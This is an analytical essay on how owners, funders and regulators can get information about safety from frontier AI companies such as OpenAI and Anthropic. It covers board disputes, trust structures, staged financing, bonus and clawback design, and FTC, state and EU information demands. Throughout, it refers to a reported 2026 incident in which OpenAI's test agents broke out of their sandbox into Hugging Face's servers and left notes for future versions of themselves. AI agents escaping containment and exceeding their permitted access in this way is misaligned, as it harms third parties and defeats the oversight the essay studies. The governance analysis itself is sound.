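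Toner gave examples on a TED podcast the following May. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), she said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well these were working (Marcus, *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*). One critic answered that developers already had access to the model behind ChatGPT before the launch. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the directors heard about the launch from social media.

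Other incidents bear more directly on safety. Hagey (2025) reported in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was about to release. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a meeting.

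The case against Altman came mostly from inside management. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz (2026), reports that in the autumn of 2023 Sutskever sent three fellow directors secret memos about Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The memos drew on some seventy pages of messages from Slack, the office chat service, and Sutskever sent them in a form that would disappear because he feared Altman, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*. In an October 2025 deposition for a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots about Altman had come from Murati. Toner called the chief executive the board's "main conduit to the company". She said that other executives had also come forward, many of whom had been afraid to, and that the directors had kept their plans quiet because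 they feared Altman too.

Secrecy let the directors act but left them with little evidence to show when the staff revolted. Employees and investors had to choose between a popular chief executive and a one-sentence accusation. If the directors had compiled documented evidence that they could publish, some employees might have sided with them, though equity would still have given the staff a strong reason not to.

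After Altman returned, the new board had the law firm WilmerHale review his dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm interviewed dozens of people, examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Taylor and Summers relied on the review in their reply to Toner and McCauley in The Economist. Marcus objected in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the old board had never claimed there was an immediate danger, only that Altman had lacked candour.

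Marcus is right about what the directors claimed, and the distinction between candour and safety is less sharp than the review suggests. Directors who cannot inspect a safety process themselves have to rely on the chief executive's account of it. If they stop believing him, they lose their information about safety. Yet dismissing him did not give the directors that information. The public record on GPT-4's approvals comes from interviews and journalism that appeared months or years afterwards.

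Reporting and litigation in 2026 added to that record but did not settle the dispute. Farrow and Marantz, as quoted by Mowshowitz, described a tense call after the dismissal in which the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he doesn't recall it. Court documents from Musk's case showed that Altman had more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page by critics of the company. Litigants can compel each other to disclose such information, but by Hagey's account, the directors in 2023 learned about the startup fund because one of them overheard a conversation at a dinner party.

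### OpenAI's board after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Stokel-Walker explains in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated the plan and set conditions before allowing it. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Rob Bonta said he had won concessions to protect the charity's assets and put safety first.

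Some of these conditions cover information as well as votes. The Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own thresholds. Under Delaware's conditions, the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Day to day, however, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can therefore stop a release only if it hears in time about something that management has already judged acceptable.

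Nine of the foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the California agreement's deadline for adding a second independent director. Christiano observes the company's board without a vote. If all eleven vote, dismissing the company's directors takes six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need four colleagues willing to act against a board they sit on.

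One advantage of overlap is that directors who also sit on the company's board hear what management tells it. A foundation with no shared directors would know even less. But Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said that outsiders can hardly judge how well the arrangement works, because the company has to publish so little. The *OpenAI Report Card* questions whether the foundation has given the safety committee enough staff.

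### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's safety-minded owner is a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has five trustees with no financial interest in the company and holds a special class of share, Class T, that elects directors. In the original design, the trust chose one director of five and would work up to a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees were also entitled to advance notice of certain key board actions, a small information right of the kind the US government gave up at Intel.

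Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The cover of its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes the trust as generally able to elect and remove a majority of the board. It also describes a single new share, held by a company the co-founders set up, that carries 50.1% of the votes on everything else shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors. Seven founders control that share, and any four of them can decide how it votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so together the seven hold roughly 61%.

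The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. Of seven directors, the trust elects three and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. (Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove all four, including the seventh.) KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

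Suppose the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was hiding a danger. They cannot dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade or replace the three directors they elect and, if the three directors the founders elect stood by him, win the seventh director's vote. If the seventh refused, the trustees would need the committee's consent to replace that director. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that the trust "may not be able to remove a majority".

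According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), founders and employees acting together can also overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the listing, had already pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The power to overrule the trust protects the company against foolish trustees, but it also leaves the trust weakest when most insiders oppose it, as OpenAI's staff opposed its board in 2023.

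The trustees are more independent than most of OpenAI's directors, but they have less direct access to the evidence. Two directors, the drug-company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Gadinis expects the stock market listing to bring out much more information, because investors will ask questions and securities law will require some answers.

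KSL reports that Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. Under section 141(k), shareholders could then by default remove directors only for cause, which would require evidence of misconduct.

### What a successor has reason to reveal

The best argument that removal produces information is that a successor has little reason to hide the problems he inherits. If a new chief executive reveals them at once, his predecessor takes the blame, expectations fall, and any later improvement counts in his favour. In the disclosure condition, q, his chance of being dismissed for admitting an inherited fault, is close to zero, so he will admit it even if nobody is likely to find it.

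Accounting research bears this out in part. When a company takes a write-down, it admits that something it owns is worth less than its books show. *Asset Writedowns* (Strong and Meyer, 1987) found that a change in senior management was the most important determinant of the decision to take one, especially if the new chief executive came from outside. *Earnings Management and Nonroutine Executive Changes* (Pourciau, 1993) examined abrupt changes of chief executive, the closest cases to dismissal. It found that new executives made accounting choices that lowered profits in their first year and raised them in the next, and that they recorded large write-offs in the first year. *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions* (Weisbach, 1995) found that companies are more likely to sell off a bad acquisition around a change of management, even when the old chief executive had retired at 65.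 This suggests that it is enough for the successor to have a new perspective, or at least a reputation that isn't tied to the acquisition.

Two studies suggest that not all of these changes reveal problems the previous executives had hidden. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover*, examined research spending, advertising, investment and accounting adjustments around departures. They concluded that poor performance explained most of the changes, since it leads companies both to cut budgets and to replace their chief executives. To the extent that managers did use their discretion, they did so at companies that were already doing badly. The rebound in profits that Pourciau found also suggests that some new executives exaggerate the problems they inherit. Contrary to her expectations, the departing executives had also lowered profits in their last year,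 so they were not simply hiding losses for their successors to find.

The argument has some force for AI safety too. A new chief executive at a frontier developer could order an audit in his first week, invite outside investigators and tell staff that nobody would be punished for reporting old faults. The owner's promise not to punish him for those faults is unusually believable, because the owner gains nothing by dismissing someone who has just arrived and did nothing wrong. Shear made a similar promise in November 2023, saying that within thirty days he would have an independent investigator produce a full report on the events that led to the dismissal, but he held the job for about three days.

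But a write-down is much easier to admit to than a dangerous model. The asset is already in the accounts, an auditor checks its value each year, and reducing that value costs the company no cash. The accounts have no such entry for a model's danger, so someone has to discover it first. A chief executive who took over OpenAI on 7 July 2026 would have had the same incomplete briefing as his predecessor. If he had found out, the remedy would have been to stop the tests or withdraw a product, at his own expense and in his first year.

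The incentive also fades quickly. Once the new chief executive has approved a release, the model's faults are partly his, and q rises towards its value for his predecessor. An insider starts with some of that blame, since a promoted research chief has probably approved the systems he would have to criticize. An outsider starts with none of it but depends entirely on the staff to tell him where to look. At General Motors, for example, engineers' knowledge of a deadly ignition fault stayed buried long after the government forced out the chief executive.

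If one chief executive in ten leaves each year, an owner can also expect a successor's account of inherited problems only about once a decade. By contrast, OpenAI's agents took less than seven weeks to get from the first posts on their message board to Hugging Face's servers.

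## Withholding capital and setting pay

A chief executive may leave only once a decade, but a company that spends more than it earns has to raise money every year or two. Anyone who supplies that money can ask for evidence first.

### Paying in stages

Investors who commit a large sum often pay it in instalments, called tranches. The contract attaches a condition to each tranche, such as installing a certain number of chips. When the company thinks it has met the condition, it sends evidence to the investor, who either releases the money or refuses. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 start-ups and found that investors paid in shorter stages, and so checked more often, in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending.

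An owner could make safety evidence a condition in the same way. Suppose it offers a frontier developer $4 billion now and $6 billion once an independent laboratory has tested the next model with its safeguards off. If the company gets the $6 billion only when the model passes, an executive who knows of a fault has a new reason to hide it or to look for a lenient laboratory. If the company gets the money when the laboratory sends its full report to the owner, whatever the result, withholding a bad report would cost the company $6 billion. This also removes the difficulty Dye identified, because the owner knows a test took place.

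But the owner will read the report before deciding on the next round of funding. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, modelled an investor who can abandon a project after an interim result. This gives the entrepreneur a reason to make that result look better than it is. An owner who wants honest tests therefore has to limit its freedom to abandon the project after a bad one. That is the same kind of promise as not dismissing the manager, and it is about as hard to believe.

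### What funders ask for now

The largest staged deal in the industry was Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI, announced in February 2026. Amazon said it would invest $15 billion at once and $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". According to GeekWire, Amazon could have to pay the rest if OpenAI listed on the stock market or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. The definition of that event and the conditions OpenAI had to satisfy before each purchase are redacted in the public filing. Amazon could also choose to pay early, and it did so before OpenAI had listed, without giving a reason. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion between 30 June and 31 July.

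OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same July. Amazon may have asked searching questions in private, but it made its last payment before METR published its findings on 26 August.

Google can tie its funding of Anthropic to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity, though the targets are blacked out (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent on its chips at 9% interest, which rises to 13% during what the contract calls a Breach Period. A safety clause could also raise the interest rate after a breach, which would penalize the company without cutting off its funding.

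Apart from the redacted ones, these conditions concern chips, capacity, revenue and listings. A chip supplier knows how many chips it has delivered, and auditors check revenue once a year. Even so, funders can be badly wrong about revenue between audits. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Investors who could be that wrong about the company's sales would have little hope of checking, without help, a claim that its agents had stayed inside their sandboxes.

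### Whether anyone could afford to refuse

A threat to withhold money works only if the company needs the money and cannot get it elsewhere, and if whoever makes the threat can bear the cost of refusing.

Anthropic hardly needs outside capital at present. Mowshowitz calculated from its October filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The listing added about $117 billion after fees. Its operations nearly break even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*) and an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, so it may well need outside money again in a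 few years. But only $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, less than a third of its cash.

Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares when the listing closed, and those purchases count towards money they had promised on condition that Anthropic met certain targets. Anthropic now has that cash whether or not it meets them. Google still has $10 billion of the promised money to offer, and AMD has $2.5 billion.

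Refusing would also be expensive for the funders. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock, and *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion before the listing, which would make Amazon's stake worth about $220 billion. If news of a refusal lowered the share price by 7%, Amazon would lose about $15 billion, the same amount as the maximum it had still agreed to provide, according to the October filing. It would also be withholding money from a customer that has promised to spend at least $110 billion on its cloud services by 2036.

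OpenAI is more exposed. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. The company had hoped to raise at least $30 billion this autumn at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that it cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as worries grew about whether spending on AI infrastructure could last. By 12 November it had raised $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That would cover about four months of losses at the third-quarter rate. But OpenAI also raised $122 billion in March, so it does not yet depend on each new round to keep operating.

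Investors can still make OpenAI accept less money at a lower price, and they have just done so for commercial reasons. A single investor that demanded incident logs would probably lose its place to one that didn't. Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank and a group from the United Arab Emirates were in the round. If the main investors demanded the logs together, OpenAI would have to listen, and the best time to ask would be before its own listing, which it expects in 2027.

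The investors who can attach conditions to their money and the owners who can vote are also mostly different parties. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, while the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust, which choose directors, do not fund the companies. A government that received its shares as a gift, as some proposals in Washington envisage, would have no instalments to hold back either. An owner with votes can instead stage the company's own spending. Its directors could release computing power for a large training run in blocks, each depending on an outside test report. Other investors could not undercut this, and it would work even at a company that funds itself from revenue. It requires directors who are willing to stand up to management and able to tell a thorough report from a superficial one.

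### Bonuses and the work they leave out

Owners also influence executives through pay, but attaching a bonus to safety can backfire. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employee divides his attention between tasks, and how burdensome he finds the work depends on the total attention he gives. He will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and he doesn't mind how he splits it.

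Suppose a research chief is content to work 50 hours a week, and the owner asks for 30 hours on new products and 20 on safety. The owner can measure product work but not safety work, and pays $100 for each hour's worth of measured output. Every hour the chief moves from safety to products earns him $100 without lengthening his week, so he moves all 20. Holmström and Milgrom show that an owner who needs both kinds of work but can measure only one does best to pay no bonus. Their model also suggests an option boards seldom consider, which is to get more safety work by cutting the reward for launching products. This doesn't require measuring safety.

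The same problem arises within safety, because some dangers are easier to count than others. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed eleven people. Its bonus formula used the rate of recorded injuries and their potential severity, and the company told shareholders that by those measures 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Its senior executives received safety bonuses and, after a public outcry, gave them to a memorial fund. The formula mostly measured everyday accidents and took little account of the risk of a blowout.

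Bonuses for low injury rates might also lead people to hide injuries, though the evidence for this is thin. The US Government Accountability Office (2012), in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs*, surveyed a national sample of manufacturers and estimated that 22% rewarded workers for low injury rates. It found only two studies that tested whether safety incentives reduced reporting, and neither detected a relationship. The experts and industry officials it interviewed still thought that rate-based prizes could discourage reports.

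*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb et al., 2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters, fewer than half of whom said that injuries on their current site were reported all or most of the time. Reporting was about 50% less common where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt. Otherwise, the survey found little sign that incentive schemes were linked to reporting. The workers were surveyed only once, so the results cannot establish cause, but they suggest that workers keep quiet more because they fear punishment (a high q in the disclosure condition) than because they want the prize. Executives' bonuses are much larger than carpenters' prizes, so these studies are an uncertain guide to how executives would respond.

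Microsoft is a test case at that level. In 2023 hackers whom the US government linked to China read email at 22 organizations that used Microsoft's services. A federal review board concluded in April 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had admitted in November 2023 that its published explanation of the break-in was wrong, but did not correct it until the following March. Microsoft then announced that from July 2024 a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity, which the compensation committee of Microsoft's own board would judge. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year that had just ended, and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, most of it in stock.

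The scheme may well have made security a higher priority inside Microsoft. But outsiders had established the facts before the scheme began, and the committee that now awards the bonus depends on the company's own staff for much of what it knows.

### A bonus that honesty puts at risk

A safety bonus also changes the manager's choice between admitting a problem and hiding it. Call the bonus B, and suppose that he loses it if he admits a problem. If he hides the problem he keeps the bonus, unless someone finds out and the company claws it back, meaning that it makes him return the money. The disclosure condition becomes

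qW + B ≤ p(W + F + B).

With the earlier figures (a $10 million job, an even chance of dismissal after an admission, a one-in-ten chance of discovery) and a $2 million bonus, admitting the problem costs the manager $7 million on average. For hiding it to cost as much, the penalty F has to be $58 million, up from $40 million with no bonus. Without the clawback, F has to be $60 million. Each dollar of bonus raises the necessary penalty by nine dollars with a clawback and by ten without.

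| Chance of discovery (p) | No bonus | Lost on admission, no clawback | Lost on admission, with clawback | Kept on admission, with clawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $40.0m | $60.0m | $58.0m | $38.0m |
| 0.3 | $6.7m | $13.3m | $11.3m | $4.7m |
| 0.6 | none | $1.7m | none | none |

*Penalty needed to make the manager admit the problem*

A clawback deters a manager only as much as a $2 million fine would. When the probability of discovery, p, is low, he expects the clawback to cost him $200,000, but he is certain to lose $2 million by speaking up. At p = 0.6, the clawback is enough without a penalty.

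At a listed AI company, the share price is likely to matter more to an executive than any bonus. Financial Express reports that 5,058,340 shares vested in 2025 for each of Dario and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic. At $88.91, the closing price on the Friday after the listing, that many shares are worth about $450 million. An executive who held them would lose about $22 million if admitting a serious fault cut the price by 5%. Substituting that loss for B gives a necessary penalty of about $240 million.

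### Why the American clawback rule stops at the accounts

Since late 2023, companies listed on American exchanges have had to adopt a clawback policy under Exchange Act Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission issued in 2022 on instructions from Congress. If a company has to correct material errors in its accounts, it must recover any pay from the previous three financial years that its executive officers would not have received on the corrected figures. This applies even to executives who acted honestly, and the company may not insure or compensate them for the loss. An exchange can delist a company that fails to comply.

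Suppose an executive was paid $2 million because the company reported a profit of $1 billion, but the corrected profit of $800 million would have earned him $1.5 million. The company must recover the $500,000 difference. The rule can be this strict because a restatement triggers the recovery and provides the corrected profit and the amount owed, all backed by accounting standards and auditors. A false safety report has no such trigger, because no standard obliges a developer to restate its incident count. There is also no formula for what a chief executive should have earned if the directors had known about a message board for agents.

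The rule covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it excludes bonuses for meeting safety milestones and stock that vests with time. Financial Express reports that the 2025 stock awards to the two Amodeis vest with time and on the listing. The rule would therefore probably not cover them, although Anthropic now has to comply with it. OpenAI does not have to comply because it is not listed. Either company could write a broader policy into its contracts that covers false or incomplete safety reports. Anthropic's compensation committee would handle this there. Financial Express reports that the committee's chair is Vas Narasimhan, who also sits on the safety and risk committee.

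Such a policy could be a strong incentive because the stock is worth so much. Each of the Amodeis had about 1.7 million unvested stock units at the end of 2025, worth about $153 million at $88.91 each. Suppose that an executive keeps stock on that scale if he admits a fault but forfeits all of it if he is caught hiding one. If the chance of discovery, p, is 0.1, hiding the fault costs him about $16 million on average and admitting it costs $5 million, so he would admit it even with no other penalty. But if he also holds the $450 million of vested shares, and admission lowers the share price by 5%, admitting costs about $35 million and hiding about $19 million. He would then admit the fault only if he thought the chance of discovery was at least roughly one in five.

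### Paying people to report

The strongest reply to this argument is that paying for good results causes the trouble, and an owner can pay for reports instead. The last column of the table shows the mildest version, in which the manager keeps his bonus if he admits a problem and loses it only if he hides one. Of the bonuses in the table, only this one makes candour easier than it would be with no bonus.

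An owner can also pay the manager for the admission itself. With a $2 million bonus, a clawback and no other penalty, hiding costs the manager $1.2 million and admitting costs $7 million, so a $5.8 million reward makes the two costs equal. The reward has the same drawbacks as severance.

Rewarding the engineers and researchers who find faults makes more sense, since most of them did not decide to launch the product. Their reports are also much easier to check than a manager's silence. Someone who reports a fault can point to a log entry, or to a command that an examiner can rerun, and the owner need not pay until the examiner has checked the evidence. In the Accountability Office's survey, 14% of manufacturers rewarded behaviour such as suggesting safety improvements. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, advised in 2018 that employers could balance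 prizes for low injury rates with rewards for pointing out unsafe conditions.

Holmström and Milgrom's problem recurs if the owner pays staff by the number of reports, because they will submit many trivial ones and the directors will read only a small selection. Paying by seriousness avoids this, but someone independent of management has to judge how serious each report is. It also helps only with faults that staff recognize, and on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff saw no reason to stop the ExploitGym run.

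## Demanding documents and testimony

An owner who pays staff for reports learns only what the staff notice and choose to send. An authority with a compulsory information power can order a company to produce documents, written answers or testimony, and can go to court or impose a fine if the company refuses. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and the European Commission both used such powers on OpenAI and Anthropic. Several American states used theirs on OpenAI.

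### From resolution to contempt

The FTC's usual tool in consumer cases is the civil investigative demand, which newspapers often call a civil subpoena. The agency can issue one before deciding whether to sue, and can use it to require a company to hand over existing documents, answer written questions, compile reports or send people to testify under oath.

Before the FTC's staff lawyers can issue a demand, the commissioners must pass a resolution describing what the agency is investigating, and one of them must sign the demand. In November 2023 they passed a resolution on products and services that use AI. It is valid for ten years, so the staff may not have needed a new vote in 2026. Once a demand is signed, the agency serves it on the company, tells the company what conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct may break, and sets a deadline for the answer.

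The company's lawyers have to meet the staff within 14 days. The two sides bargain over whose files to search, which keywords to use, what period to cover and what to produce first. Staff also have reason to narrow a demand, because a company that took it literally could send them more than they could read. If the bargaining fails, the company can petition the commissioners to limit or quash (cancel) the demand. It normally has 20 days from service to file, and it can raise only objections it has already raised with the staff. The FTC publishes these petitions, which deters companies that want to keep an investigation quiet from filing. The commissioners have 40 days to rule, and they seldom side with the company.

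A company that still refuses pays no fine at this stage. The FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order. The agency sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. If either company had petitioned on the twentieth day, 3 November, the commissioners would have had until 13 December to rule, and a court case could have started only after that.

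Whoever responds for the company must swear that it has produced everything it holds that the demand covers. Witnesses testify to FTC staff in private, with a lawyer beside them. A company cannot refuse to hand over records because they might incriminate it, but an executive can refuse to answer questions on that ground.

### How little an agency has to show

American courts enforce most demands, for reasons that go back to *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices, and later told them to file detailed reports showing that they had obeyed. Two refused. The Supreme Court compared the agency to a grand jury, which may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or even to reassure itself that nobody is violating it. A court should enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand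 is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the tax authority sought a laundry company's records for years it had already examined. The time limit for charging more tax had passed unless there had been fraud, and the laundry's president wanted the authority to show first that it had grounds to suspect any. The Supreme Court held that the authority didn't need to show this, but did need to show that it had a legitimate purpose, that the records might be relevant to that purpose, that it did not already have them, and that it had followed its own procedures. The Court added that judges should not enforce a demand meant to harass someone or to force them to settle another dispute.

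So the law requires very little suspicion. On 7 July 2026, a regulator with authority over the subject could easily have justified a demand for OpenAI's incident files, if it had known to ask for them.

Authority is the harder condition to meet for AI safety. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and an internal test of a model that nobody can buy doesn't fit easily into either category. The agency can get around this by looking at what companies promised. Curi (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* that the October demands ask for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. If a company told customers that it tested its models in secure conditions, the test records are relevant to whether it deceived them. Judges usually leave finer questions about an agency's authority until it brings a case.

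An AI company could also argue that a demand has an improper purpose. In August 2025 a federal trial judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, at an early stage of the case because she thought the agency was probably retaliating for the group's reporting. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so a company that had quarrelled with the White House might try the same argument. That argument would be hard to win after AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers.

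### What the Americans asked for

The states moved before the FTC. On 12 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, called it the broadest state investigation of an AI company so far. After the break-in, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in seeking information from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Alabama, one of the 15, later issued its own subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on 24 August.

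The FTC's demands run to more than 50 pages each, according to Curi, who cites an unnamed source. They also cover privacy policies. The agency plans to send demands to outside AI organizations and to make top AI executives testify about their products. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but would say nothing more. CBS also wrote that the executives might have to testify before Congress. That is probably an error, since the FTC can compel testimony only for its own investigations.

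The FTC's demands are not public, but Alabama's subpoena is. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests addressed to the company, the OpenAI Foundation and their board members, so the owner has to answer as well. The state's lawyers drew on published material to write the requests. They defined the July break-in by reference to OpenAI's first blog post about it and Hugging Face's technical timeline. One request quotes Reuters on a model that had left notes "apparently for future versions of itself", and another names ExploitGym, citing OpenAI's post.

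OpenAI published its technical report two days after Alabama announced the subpoena, so the subpoena's drafters could not ask about the 27 June alert by name. Instead, they asked for every document relating to the testing that led to the break-in, and for all materials relating to OpenAI's discovery or awareness of it. The second request covers the June alert only if OpenAI's lawyers accept that staff who saw odd network traffic, without knowing where it would lead, were becoming aware of the break-in. A broad request can cover documents an agency doesn't know about, but the company first decides which documents fall within it.

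Another request is for all materials relating to the unreleased model. Taken literally, that would include its training data, its code and the model itself. Nobody expects OpenAI to send these to the state's lawyers in Montgomery. The two sides negotiate what OpenAI will actually hand over, and the state's lawyers have to do so without knowing, as the company does, what materials exist.

In California, the bargaining went badly. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about the break-in and about cybersecurity incidents and risks in general, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued less than seven weeks later. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had answered the state's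 subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office to share information, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

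No court has decided who is right. But even on the state's account, OpenAI did disclose how often it had lost control of its agents. Someone who asks a general question can learn things they did not suspect, if the company has kept a count and must report it. By suing, Bonta also gained the right to demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision, though OpenAI can do the same to the state. His suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls as defendants.

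### Requests under the EU's AI Act

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to supply the technical documentation the Act obliges it to keep, plus any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the provider is complying. According to Mondaq, the Commission can enforce the Act against these providers from 2 August 2026.

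The Commission's AI Office may begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in effect an informal conversation. If it then sends a request for information, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

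Article 94 gives providers procedural rights borrowed from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks. Before the Commission takes a measure against a company, it must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. It must also explain how the company can appeal. These rights matter most when the Commission moves towards a fine or a restriction. A mere request probably does not count as a measure, and the Act has no equivalent of the petition to quash.

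| | FTC civil investigative demand | Article 91 request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may receive it | Anyone who may hold relevant evidence | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| What the authority can get | Documents, written answers, reports, sworn testimony | Documentation and written information |
| What it must be investigating | Unfair or deceptive practices | Compliance with the AI Act |
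| If the company refuses | The FTC asks a court to order compliance | The Commission can impose a fine, which the company can contest in the EU's courts |

If a company refuses a demand for information, an American agency has to go to court to enforce it. The European Commission can fine the company, which then has to go to court to appeal. Refusing is riskier in Europe, because the company may not find out it was wrong until it loses that appeal. However, the Commission cannot use Article 91 to question an executive under oath.

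EU courts review the wording of such requests. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), a competition case about cement, the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. An AI developer might make the same argument against an Article 91 request, but it is unclear whether the court would hear the challenge before the Commission had fined anyone.

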